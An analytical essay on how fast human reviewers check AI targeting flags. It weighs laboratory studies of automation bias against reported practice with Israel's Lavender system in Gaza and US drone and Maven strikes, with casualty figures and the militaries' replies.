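Seventeen volunteers in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it for 2.5 seconds, and the volunteers had to press a button for "target" or "non-target" before the marker vanished. The marker turned red if the software classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. The volunteers knew the software could be wrong.

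The colour was right 78% of the time in the condition where it appeared immediately, and 90% of the time in the condition where it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds.

| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' accuracy when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Volunteers' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of simulated eight-person teams when the advice was wrong | 74.2% | 100% |

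Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance", while delayed advice gave people time to form their own impression and then hesitate. Total time was the same in both conditions, so on this account the important factor is how long a person looks before the advice appears.

The experiment can't establish this, because the delayed advice was also more reliable. That difference might have worked against the result, since people tend to trust a more accurate system more. But the volunteers may also have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to the delay. They all went through the conditions in the same order, and the paper describes its blocks of trials as equal in workload in one place and as alternating between low and high workload in another. The 61.1% figure also depends on few cases, since each volunteer would have seen only about 15 wrong pieces of delayed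 advice.

The teams were simulated by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. Baker and colleagues attribute the instant-advice teams' lower score to shared errors, because the software misled everyone in the same way. That is plausible, and the same problem arises when several offices approve a target from one file. However, the members of those teams were also less accurate individually. A majority vote among people who are each right half the time would be right only about half the time even if their errors were independent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors.

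### When the person answers first

Kahn and colleagues tested future army officers, who answered before seeing a recommendation rather than after. In May 2025, 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Whether the recommendation was correct was random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022.

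In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, performance in practice and other differences. Cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of cases when it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

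These percentages probably understate how persuasive the advice was. The number of trials suggests that Kahn and colleagues counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Someone who was already wrong couldn't switch to the same wrong answer. In untimed practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets who were right at first switched after wrong advice roughly 11% of the time, and members of the public 35%.

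The same counting affects the paper's other main finding, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. In many of those trials, participants may have kept their answer because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets had military training and more education in AI than the public. They were also better at recognising the aircraft and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think training explains the difference but say they can't prove it. They also don't report whether 7 seconds led to more switching than 10, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a tighter time limit has.

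An earlier study found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers in a simulation to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. These volunteers, too, had answered before seeing the machine's opinion, so answering first does not guarantee independence. The images left them uncertain, whereas Kahn and colleagues' main comparison covers only cases that participants could check for themselves. A reviewer who can't check may have little reason to trust her own first answer over the machine's.

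Experts can behave differently again. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians from six health systems a limited time to assess 12 fictional injured children. The clinicians had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI support, some with a display that organised the patient's information, and some with that display plus a recommendation that was wrong a quarter of the time.

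The clinicians were right in about 55% of decisions without support. When they were given both information and a recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high, and they took no longer to decide. Information alone had no clear effect. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, and in two of those they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

The recommendation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. It appeared only after a recording had finished describing the patient, and many clinicians had answered by then. Those early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for early answers in cases with the information display alone, although clinicians had seen the same kind of display in both. The time limit was also mild, since clinicians ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. Still, the study is some evidence that trained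 people in a hurry can use fallible advice without being misled by it.

The clinicians chose an answer before hearing the results of the physical examination in about half of the cases, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. An expert with the same habit in a targeting cell might resist a bad flag but also stick with her own first impression of the van, even if it was wrong.

### Does less time mean more reliance on the machine?

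Having less time increased people's reliance on software in one experiment and reduced it in another. In the first, by Rastogi and colleagues and described by Mastrianni and colleagues, volunteers saw the software's prediction at the start of the task. Those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. In the second, Cao and colleagues showed the recommendation after volunteers had answered, and those with less time were less likely to replace their own answer with the software's.

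Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both results come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has. Changing an answer takes time, so a person in a hurry tends to keep the first one, whether it came from the software or from her own judgement.

Pressure doesn't always make a trained crew defer to a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

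The timing of the AI's advice also affects speed. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues (2024), summarised by Mastrianni and colleagues, volunteers chose medicines with and without time pressure. The AI gave its recommendation before their first answer, after it, or in a mix of arrangements that included no advice. Under time pressure, volunteers responded fastest when the advice came first, and were about as accurate as with the other arrangements. This seems to be a reason to show reviewers the software's answer immediately.

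Later experiments make this argument weaker for targeting. Similar average accuracy can hide a change in the kind of error, because people who copy good software will do well on average but all fail together when it is wrong. Baker and colleagues looked at right and wrong advice separately, and their volunteers did far worse with wrong advice when it arrived immediately. A commander who fears wrong strikes more than lost targets needs to know how accurate reviewers are when the flag is wrong, which an average doesn't show.

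Studies also differ in which period of time they measure. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, report from earlier studies that people rely more on AI when they have little time to observe the situation before its advice arrives. They add that having enough time to decide after the advice reduces blind adherence. This second finding seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, whose volunteers accepted more advice when they had longer to decide. Both could be true if people use the extra time to tell good advice from bad, and so accept more of the good and less of the bad. Researchers who count only how often people agree with the software can't distinguish such judgment from deference.

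The distinction between the two periods matters for the two causes of haste. A crew that has followed a van for ten minutes before software identifies it as the commander's has already formed its own impression. If the van then nears a tunnel, escape pressure leaves the crew less time to reconsider, and if the anchoring account is correct, they will probably keep that impression, whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer with a queue of flagged buildings usually sees the software's label before she has made her own judgment, as with Maven's yellow box. Volume pressure leaves her less time to question the label, so it should make her more likely to accept it. No published experiment has tested this prediction on military analysts using such a display.

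Workload has an effect separate from that of time per object. A person may have 12 seconds for each object whether she has one or ten, but with ten she also has to remember where she is, recover from interruptions and decide what to leave undone. Kaza and colleagues kept every round at two minutes, so adding objects also reduced the average time for each. Their volunteers rested between rounds, which removed the fatigue of a long shift. To separate the effects of workload and time, a researcher would have to give some volunteers a few objects and others many, with the same short time limit for each object.

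### From volunteers to trained crews

The tasks in these experiments are much simpler than verification. The drone volunteers compared an object with shapes they had learned, and did not have to judge who was inside a vehicle or whether that person had surrendered. They had no second sensor to consult and could not lose the target permanently. A limit of 2.5 or 10 seconds is closer to the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza than to a ten-minute check, and a person with ten minutes may work differently, not just more slowly.

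Military training should help with some parts of the work. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under stress. They still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but their communication, memory of the case and overall quality of work got worse. A drone crew under pressure might likewise complete every item on the form but forget that the van it was tracking had been out of sight for a minute.

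Wrong advice was also common in the laboratory, making up about half of the advice to the cadets, a quarter of the recommendations to the clinicians, and 10% or 22% of the colours on the drone screen. Volunteers who meet an error every few trials have reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore produce fewer wrong flags but make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain. Whether wrong strikes would rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

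As an invented example, suppose a system raises 100 wrong flags a week and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 10 get through. An improved version raises 40, but reviewers have grown used to it being right and catch only 70%, so 12 get through. If they caught 80%, 8 would get through. A force that tested the software without its reviewers would see the fall from 100 wrong flags to 40, but not the rise from 10 to 12 in those that get through.

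The experiments also largely leave out rank and responsibility. No participant had a commander waiting for an answer or had to explain afterwards why they had overruled the software. In the study by Mastrianni and colleagues, a surgical trainee said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real life. Other clinicians worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation. A junior intelligence analyst may have similar fears, which a military organisation can increase or reduce through its orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, even people with no bias of their own will make bad decisions.

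### What a person's approval proves

The Pentagon publicly answers concerns about AI targeting by saying that people remain in charge. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators at a hearing in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held in Congress on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. One argued that having an approval button does not prove that a person controls the outcome.

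The testimony is an argument rather than a measurement, but the drone experiment shows that people can have the final decision without improving much on the software. Every volunteer had a button and was free to disagree with the software. With instant advice that was right 78% of the time, the published figures imply that the volunteers were right in about 79% of all cases (0.78 × 87.1% + 0.22 × 50.2%), barely more often than the software. With the delayed advice, they were right in about 87%, slightly less often than the software, which was right in 90%. Baker and colleagues report no results for people working without advice, so the volunteers might have done even worse alone.

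Two and a half seconds in bad light is a severe test, whereas O'Callaghan's analysts had an hour and improved greatly on their algorithm. Either result is possible when a person has to press an approval button. A force could find out which result its own reviewers come closer to by slipping flags it knows to be wrong into their queue and counting how many they reject at their normal speed.

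## Review and tracking in Israel's Gaza campaign

The fullest public account of people reviewing AI flags in a war comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about their work after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what they said.

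The Lavender program flags people who may belong to the armed wings of Hamas or the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, flags buildings. "Where's Daddy?" tracks targets and alerts staff when they come home.

### From a score to a bombed house

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's rank, find his address and find out when he was there. The list held a few dozen names, so staff could work on them individually. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, and officers didn't know who they were.

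Lavender supplied names by giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Woodcock and Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describe the method as "positive-unlabeled learning". The software receives data on some confirmed militants and on the rest of the population, but the data doesn't identify which of the others are civilians. It scores each person by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants, and the army chooses the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

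A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a person's score in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. The book doesn't name Lavender, so Lavender's inputs may differ. If they are similar, the war made some of them much weaker evidence. Human Rights Watch notes that the army ordered all residents of northern Gaza to leave on 13 October. After that, a change of address did little to distinguish a militant from anyone else.

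After Lavender flagged a man, an officer made a short check and staff entered his name in "Where's Daddy?" or a similar program. When the program registered him at home, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Aircraft struck it, usually at night. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior members, which usually destroyed the whole house.

### What twenty seconds could establish

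Four of the officers said that Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold for flagging someone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so officers assumed that flagging a woman was a mistake.

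At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, they take 18,500 hours, which would occupy about 165 people working eight-hour shifts every day for two weeks.

If half of the wrongly flagged people were women, the check would halve the number of wrong flags. In Wald's test, it would then add ln 2, or 0.69, to the evidence against each man who passed, compared with 2.20 for an independent check in the earlier example. The check would add nothing if all the wrongly flagged people were men.

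The errors the officers described are closer to the second case. They mentioned police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and residents with the same name and nickname as a militant. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Hearing a male voice on the line would not reveal the change of user. Comparing the voice with a recording of the suspect might have, but the army may have had no recordings of junior members it had never tracked.

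The estimate that 10% of flags were wrong comes from an internal test. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's flags by hand and found that 90% of the people were affiliated with Hamas. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 flags would be wrong. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true share could be between about 7% and 13%.

Other uncertainties are larger. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that the software at times flagged police and civil defence staff. A lower threshold brings in people who are less likely to be militants, so the share of wrong flags should have risen above the share found in the sample. The definition of a correct flag was also loose. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal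 Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted flags on such people as correct.

The army then let officers adopt Lavender's flags without examining the intelligence behind them. Automation bias of the kind measured in the laboratory experiments may have played little part, because officers who accepted flags without this check were following the procedure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

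### Waiting for the target to come home

The army's surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home. Staff therefore needed only a sign that each man had reached that address, rather than an unbroken track of his movements. Software could watch thousands of people for that sign at once. An officer identified as A. said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because it was much easier.

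This also exposed the target's family to the strike. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. According to United Nations figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, an average of 4.6 deaths per family. The figures don't show how many of those strikes began with a flag from Lavender.

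Better identification would have spared only some of these families. A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army destroyed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10% of the flags were wrong, then 90 militants, 10 wrongly flagged men and 1,000 relatives would die. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 110 people. The other 900 relatives would still die because the army chose to attack the men at home.

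Staff also stopped checking who was in the house, which they had spent a long time doing in previous wars. Instead, the officers said, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five. Such an average can be right for a district but wrong for every building in it, because whole families may leave or stay together, so that each house is either empty or full. One officer recalled the bombing of a house in which several families were hiding together without the army's knowledge.

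### The hours between the alert and the bomb

In Abraham's investigation, officers said that a substantial gap sometimes separated the alert from the strike. In one case, they understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. They then found out that he had moved to another house with his family during those seven hours. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

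Another officer said he had attacked a house "many times" when the person wasn't there. Three said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home that went ahead without the intended target inside because nobody had verified his presence in real time. B. described the air force arriving at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses that staff had marked. A man who came home at eight in the evening would have had nine hours to leave again before the strike.

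If a man has a 5% chance per hour of leaving unnoticed, there is a 30% chance that he will be gone after seven hours. Confirming that he is still there ten minutes before the bomb falls would reduce that chance to below 1%.

The army sometimes made such checks. One of the six officers said that staff double-checked the location in some cases and in others relied on the man's having been there in the last few hours. More evidence comes from *NAZA* (the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage), a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the campaign. News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that officers listened to targets talking with their wives and children, sometimes until shortly before the attack. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers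 describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that they also used children's words to confirm that a father was home. This was much better evidence of his presence than an alert several hours old, and the listeners also knew from it that his children were there.

A phone signal alone could mislead the military about where a target was. In *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), a soldier from the film recalls that the military bombed a flat after the father had gone out and left his phone behind, and says that both of the man's daughters died. The directors write in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026) that the target was absent in many cases, but they give no number.

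The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a strike in May 2024 that came less than three minutes after two young men entered an apartment block. It killed both men and the parents and three sisters of a resident, Mohsen Obeid. A neighbour later told Obeid that the men were presumably fighters. Nobody has shown that any of the three programs was involved, and the army may have been following the men for some time. But unless its staff had already studied the building, they had less than three minutes to find out that a family was inside.

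When the army was unsure of a senior commander's exact location, it sometimes attacked a larger area. One officer said the army approved killing about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, even though it had only an imprecise location for him. A resident counted 16 to 18 destroyed houses. More time might have helped the army narrow the area, or it might have let Nofal escape. The officers' accounts don't show which was more likely.

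For junior members, the army also dropped the usual check after a strike. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. In this campaign, they were told whether the building had blown up and moved on to the next target, often without knowing whether the man they had aimed at was dead. As a result, nobody can calculate how often these strikes hit a house that the target had left.

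### What the military says

Two months after the investigation, the IDF (2024) published its own account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises. According to the IDF, the Gospel directs analysts towards objects that may be connected to armed groups, and the analysts must then investigate independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval. The IDF describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says a person's inclusion in it does not make him a lawful target.

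The military has kept to this position since the film appeared. In a statement of 11 September 2026, the IDF said that only people select and approve strikes, and that nobody can verify who the film's witnesses are. In a ten-page reply in October, which Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, the IDF denied ever giving automatic approval for a fixed number of civilian deaths. It attributed many of the film's errors to witnesses who knew only the early intelligence stages of a strike.

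In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed military source lists the later stages. Planners prepare the attack, lawyers review it, and a commander approves it. The source says new information often leads the commander to reconsider even then. This is a serious objection to some of the testimony, because an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might never learn that someone else examined the case for an hour, or that a commander called off the strike. The objection is weaker for the house bombed at 3 a.m. If the officer is right that the man had left, nobody caught this at a later stage. The film-makers also say some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

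Many of the military's statements are compatible with the officers' account. For example, a person who listens to a voice for 20 seconds and then approves a target has made a human decision. The dispute is over whether staff carried out the independent examination the rules required. The military could resolve much of it by publishing how long reviews took and what share of Lavender's flags analysts rejected. The September statement contains neither figure, and Fabian reports neither from the October reply.

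The two sides also disagree about what happened after strikes. The military says that it assesses the results and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, the Turkish state broadcaster's partisan summary of a later +972 article, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150, out of tens of thousands of attacks. The two figures may count different things. According to the summary, when the army killed someone because an algorithm had flagged them, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, its records cannot show which flags were wrong.

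### How strong the evidence is

The main claims rest on different numbers of witnesses.

| Claim | Who makes it | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people | Four officers | There was no kill list; Lavender is a database |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One officer, B. | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| About 10% of flags were wrong | Officers citing an internal sample | Lavender assists analysts and does not list approved targets |
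| Bombs hit houses that the target had left | Several officers, each from particular cases | Commanders can reconsider when new information arrives |
| Nobody checked whether junior targets had died | Several officers | The military assesses the results of its strikes |

The six officers were describing their own work, and not all of them criticized it. B. had more trust in the software than in a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another officer defended accepting its errors to save time. Because these two were willing to justify the practice, it is less likely that they made it up.

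Sources disagree about when the mass bombing of junior members took place. An officer called E. said that it lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking programs received tens of thousands of names some weeks later. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people flagged, and it is not known how many of them the army attacked.

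The film's 24 witnesses provide less independent support than their number suggests. Abraham co-directed it, and he and Szor say they had already published some of the testimony as articles. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that the witnesses speak about different subjects, so they don't all corroborate one another. Former senior officers quoted by the NZ Herald are a separate source on a related point. One said reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. Two described an internal audit that found some Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. A commander who doesn't know a finding came from such software has no reason to ask for a second check.

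In *Automating civilian harm* (June 2026), Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They rely partly on Abraham's reporting for how the system works, so their paper adds a legal argument but no new evidence of what happened. The argument is strong if the officers are right, because an army that knew one flag in ten was wrong and told its staff not to look for the errors could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify each target. If analysts examined every name independently, much of the argument no longer holds.

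### Escape or volume

Fear that the target would escape cannot explain the 20-second review. Officers reviewed a name before the tracking software began looking for that person at home, so a longer review would not have made the army lose track of anyone. An army worried that a man might leave his house again after the alert would have struck quickly or kept watching the house, and in the cases the officers describe it did neither for hours. A man who sleeps at home most nights is also easy to find again, which, by the earlier arithmetic, strengthens the case for a longer check.

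Volume is a better explanation. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, who thinks 20 seconds per target makes meaningful human input nearly impossible. One of the six officers said there is no time in war to build a case against every target.

A lack of time may not fully explain the short reviews. B. said he reviewed dozens of people a day. If he reviewed 60 for 20 seconds each, the reviews took 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per person. Other work may have filled the rest of his day, but the officer who defended the short reviews also said that a junior militant did not merit the manpower. If that was the reason, the army may have been able to make time for longer reviews but decided that these cases didn't warrant them.

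The demand for strikes came from Israel's political leadership. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

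Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already said that the Gospel produced 100 targets in a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army reported having attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. That was fewer than the 750 a day of the first 48 hours, when the army was still attacking targets it had already approved. These totals are consistent with the claim that software kept the army from running out of targets, but they don't show that it made the bombing faster than it was at the start.

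In the queueing example, a reviewer hurried to keep up with flags that arrived from outside. The officers in Gaza describe commanders shouting for more targets, and staff lowering the threshold when targets ran low. One officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 names to the tracking system in a day on his own initiative.

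## What United States strikes show about haste and mistaken identity

The officers in Gaza mostly described attacks on people at home. American forces have also attacked people on the move, and in a few of those cases outsiders know how long the staff watched and what they thought they saw.

### Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American aircraft tried to kill Saddam Hussein and other leaders soon after intelligence staff located them. *Off Target* (2003), a Human Rights Watch investigation, reported 50 such strikes, none of which killed the intended person. Four strikes that Human Rights Watch examined on the ground had killed 42 civilians.

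Many of the locations came from Thuraya satellite phones, which American staff could locate only to within about 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 hectares, an area that in a city may contain dozens of houses. In Baghdad on 7 April, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in the Mansur district about 45 minutes after intelligence placed Saddam there. He survived, and an estimated 18 civilians died.

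There was real pressure to strike before the leaders escaped, because they kept moving. But more time spent on the same phone signals might not have helped, since the signals could not pinpoint the caller's house. A camera or an informant with a view of the door could have identified it, if either had arrived before he left. Human Rights Watch's count doesn't separate strikes on the wrong house from strikes on the right house after the man had gone, so it can't be used to tell whether the bombs came too early or too late.

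It does show that the method hardly ever worked. If each strike had had even a 6% chance of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been 1 in 22. By the formula for the value of a strike, an officer who expected a 6% success rate should have fired only if he thought the harm from a failed strike was less than about a sixteenth of the benefit from a successful one.

### Kabul, 2021

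On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Kabul, a drone strike killed Zamarai Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based food charity, and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans.

In the 36 hours before the strike, US staff received more than 60 reports of further threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six drones watched a compound that staff believed was used by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. *Midnight's Victims*, by the geographer Gregory, compares the military's timeline with what reporters later learned about Ahmadi's day.

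| Local time | What the military described | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla reached the compound and its occupants took a bag | Collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the boot with what staff took for explosives | Loading water containers at his office |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a compound 3 km from the airport, where a supposed accomplice approached it | Arriving home, where his children came out to meet him |
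| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hit | |

General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, which then oversaw American operations in Afghanistan, said afterwards, "This was not a rushed strike." His staff had kept an unbroken track on the car for eight hours, but they were following the wrong man.

Eight hours of video added little because the interpretation of nearly all of it depended on the assumption that the first house belonged to ISIS-K. Ahmadi's boss said his own family had lived there for more than 40 years, and he had told Afghan intelligence about a suspicious new tenant next door. The description of the car, a white Corolla, was also weak evidence. In 2013 Kabul's traffic police chief estimated that Corollas made up 80% of the city's 700,000 vehicles. If only one in ten Corollas was white, the city would have had 56,000 white ones.

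Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The crew had eight hours to study the car but only about two minutes before the launch to see who was in the courtyard. The general said the video showed a child at the compound at the start of those two minutes, though a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily have missed it.

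The military regarded this strike as self-defence. Said contrasted it with ordinary counterterrorism strikes, for which staff have days to study a person's routine. McKenzie feared that the car could reach the airport "in a matter of moments". The haste therefore came mainly from the danger the car seemed to pose rather than the risk of losing it. Firing while the car was parked was meant to protect bystanders, but it was parked at a family home.

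The danger explains why the commander didn't wait another day, but not why staff failed to use the eight hours to find out who owned the first house or who employed the driver, though the withdrawal had left them with few people in the city to ask. No public account says that AI played a part.

Long observation had misled an American crew before. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a drone crew watched passengers get out of three vehicles to pray. Transcripts that Gregory reproduces show that the crew took the prayers as a sign that the passengers were fighters. The passengers were civilians, and American helicopters later attacked them.

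### A pickup in Somalia and a vehicle in Syria

On 1 April 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup in Somalia carrying Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, who had accepted a lift that morning. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a task force had watched live video of everyone who got in and logged the movements of each "adult male". Its members mistook the woman and child for one man. The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged the two deaths but found that the staff had followed standard procedures.

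The Intercept reports that the task force spent months developing the target and then rushed the attack. The task force could not have learned in those months who would ask for a lift that day. Luul's brother, driving the other way, recognised her at a glance in the passenger seat with Mariam on her lap. A different viewing angle may have helped the drone crew more than a few extra minutes.

By then, Project Maven's software had been in Somalia for about four months. Nothing published links it to this strike, but it reportedly had a role in a strike in Syria. On the night of the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, a labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends through the village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound that American special forces were attacking. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi,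 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book, reports that most American sensors were trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died.

If the vehicle was theirs, as Shabibi says, the software correctly detected it. The failure came afterwards, when somebody decided whether the people inside were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so there is no official account of what the commander knew.

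There is also no published figure for the time between the detection and the attack. The commander may have feared that the vehicle would reach his troops, or that someone was escaping from the compound in it. Most sensors were busy, so he may also have had none free for a closer look. In that case, the software would have presented him with a decision about a target he could not check, whereas the three men would have driven home if a crew had missed their vehicle.

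### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes mistakes more common. Shabibi tried a broader comparison in *Maven's dawn*, which the monitoring group Airwars published in partnership with The Intercept in November 2026. He compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the last row is calculated from them.

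| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim to show that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

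The increase in strikes explains most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which leaves about 19 of the 54 additional deaths unexplained. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were few such strikes, roughly 9 before and 31 or slightly more after. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a rise in the share that large about one time in four.

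However, the increase in strikes and the use of AI are not entirely competing explanations, because Maven's purpose is to find more targets. If Maven caused the extra strikes, it also contributed to the deaths from them, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before.

The timing suggests that a policy change started the increase in strikes. In March 2017, President Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also began relying more on contractors. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* links the directive to a dramatic rise in reported strikes. An AFP report on SpaceWar dates the start of the surge to April 2017, eight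 months before Maven arrived.

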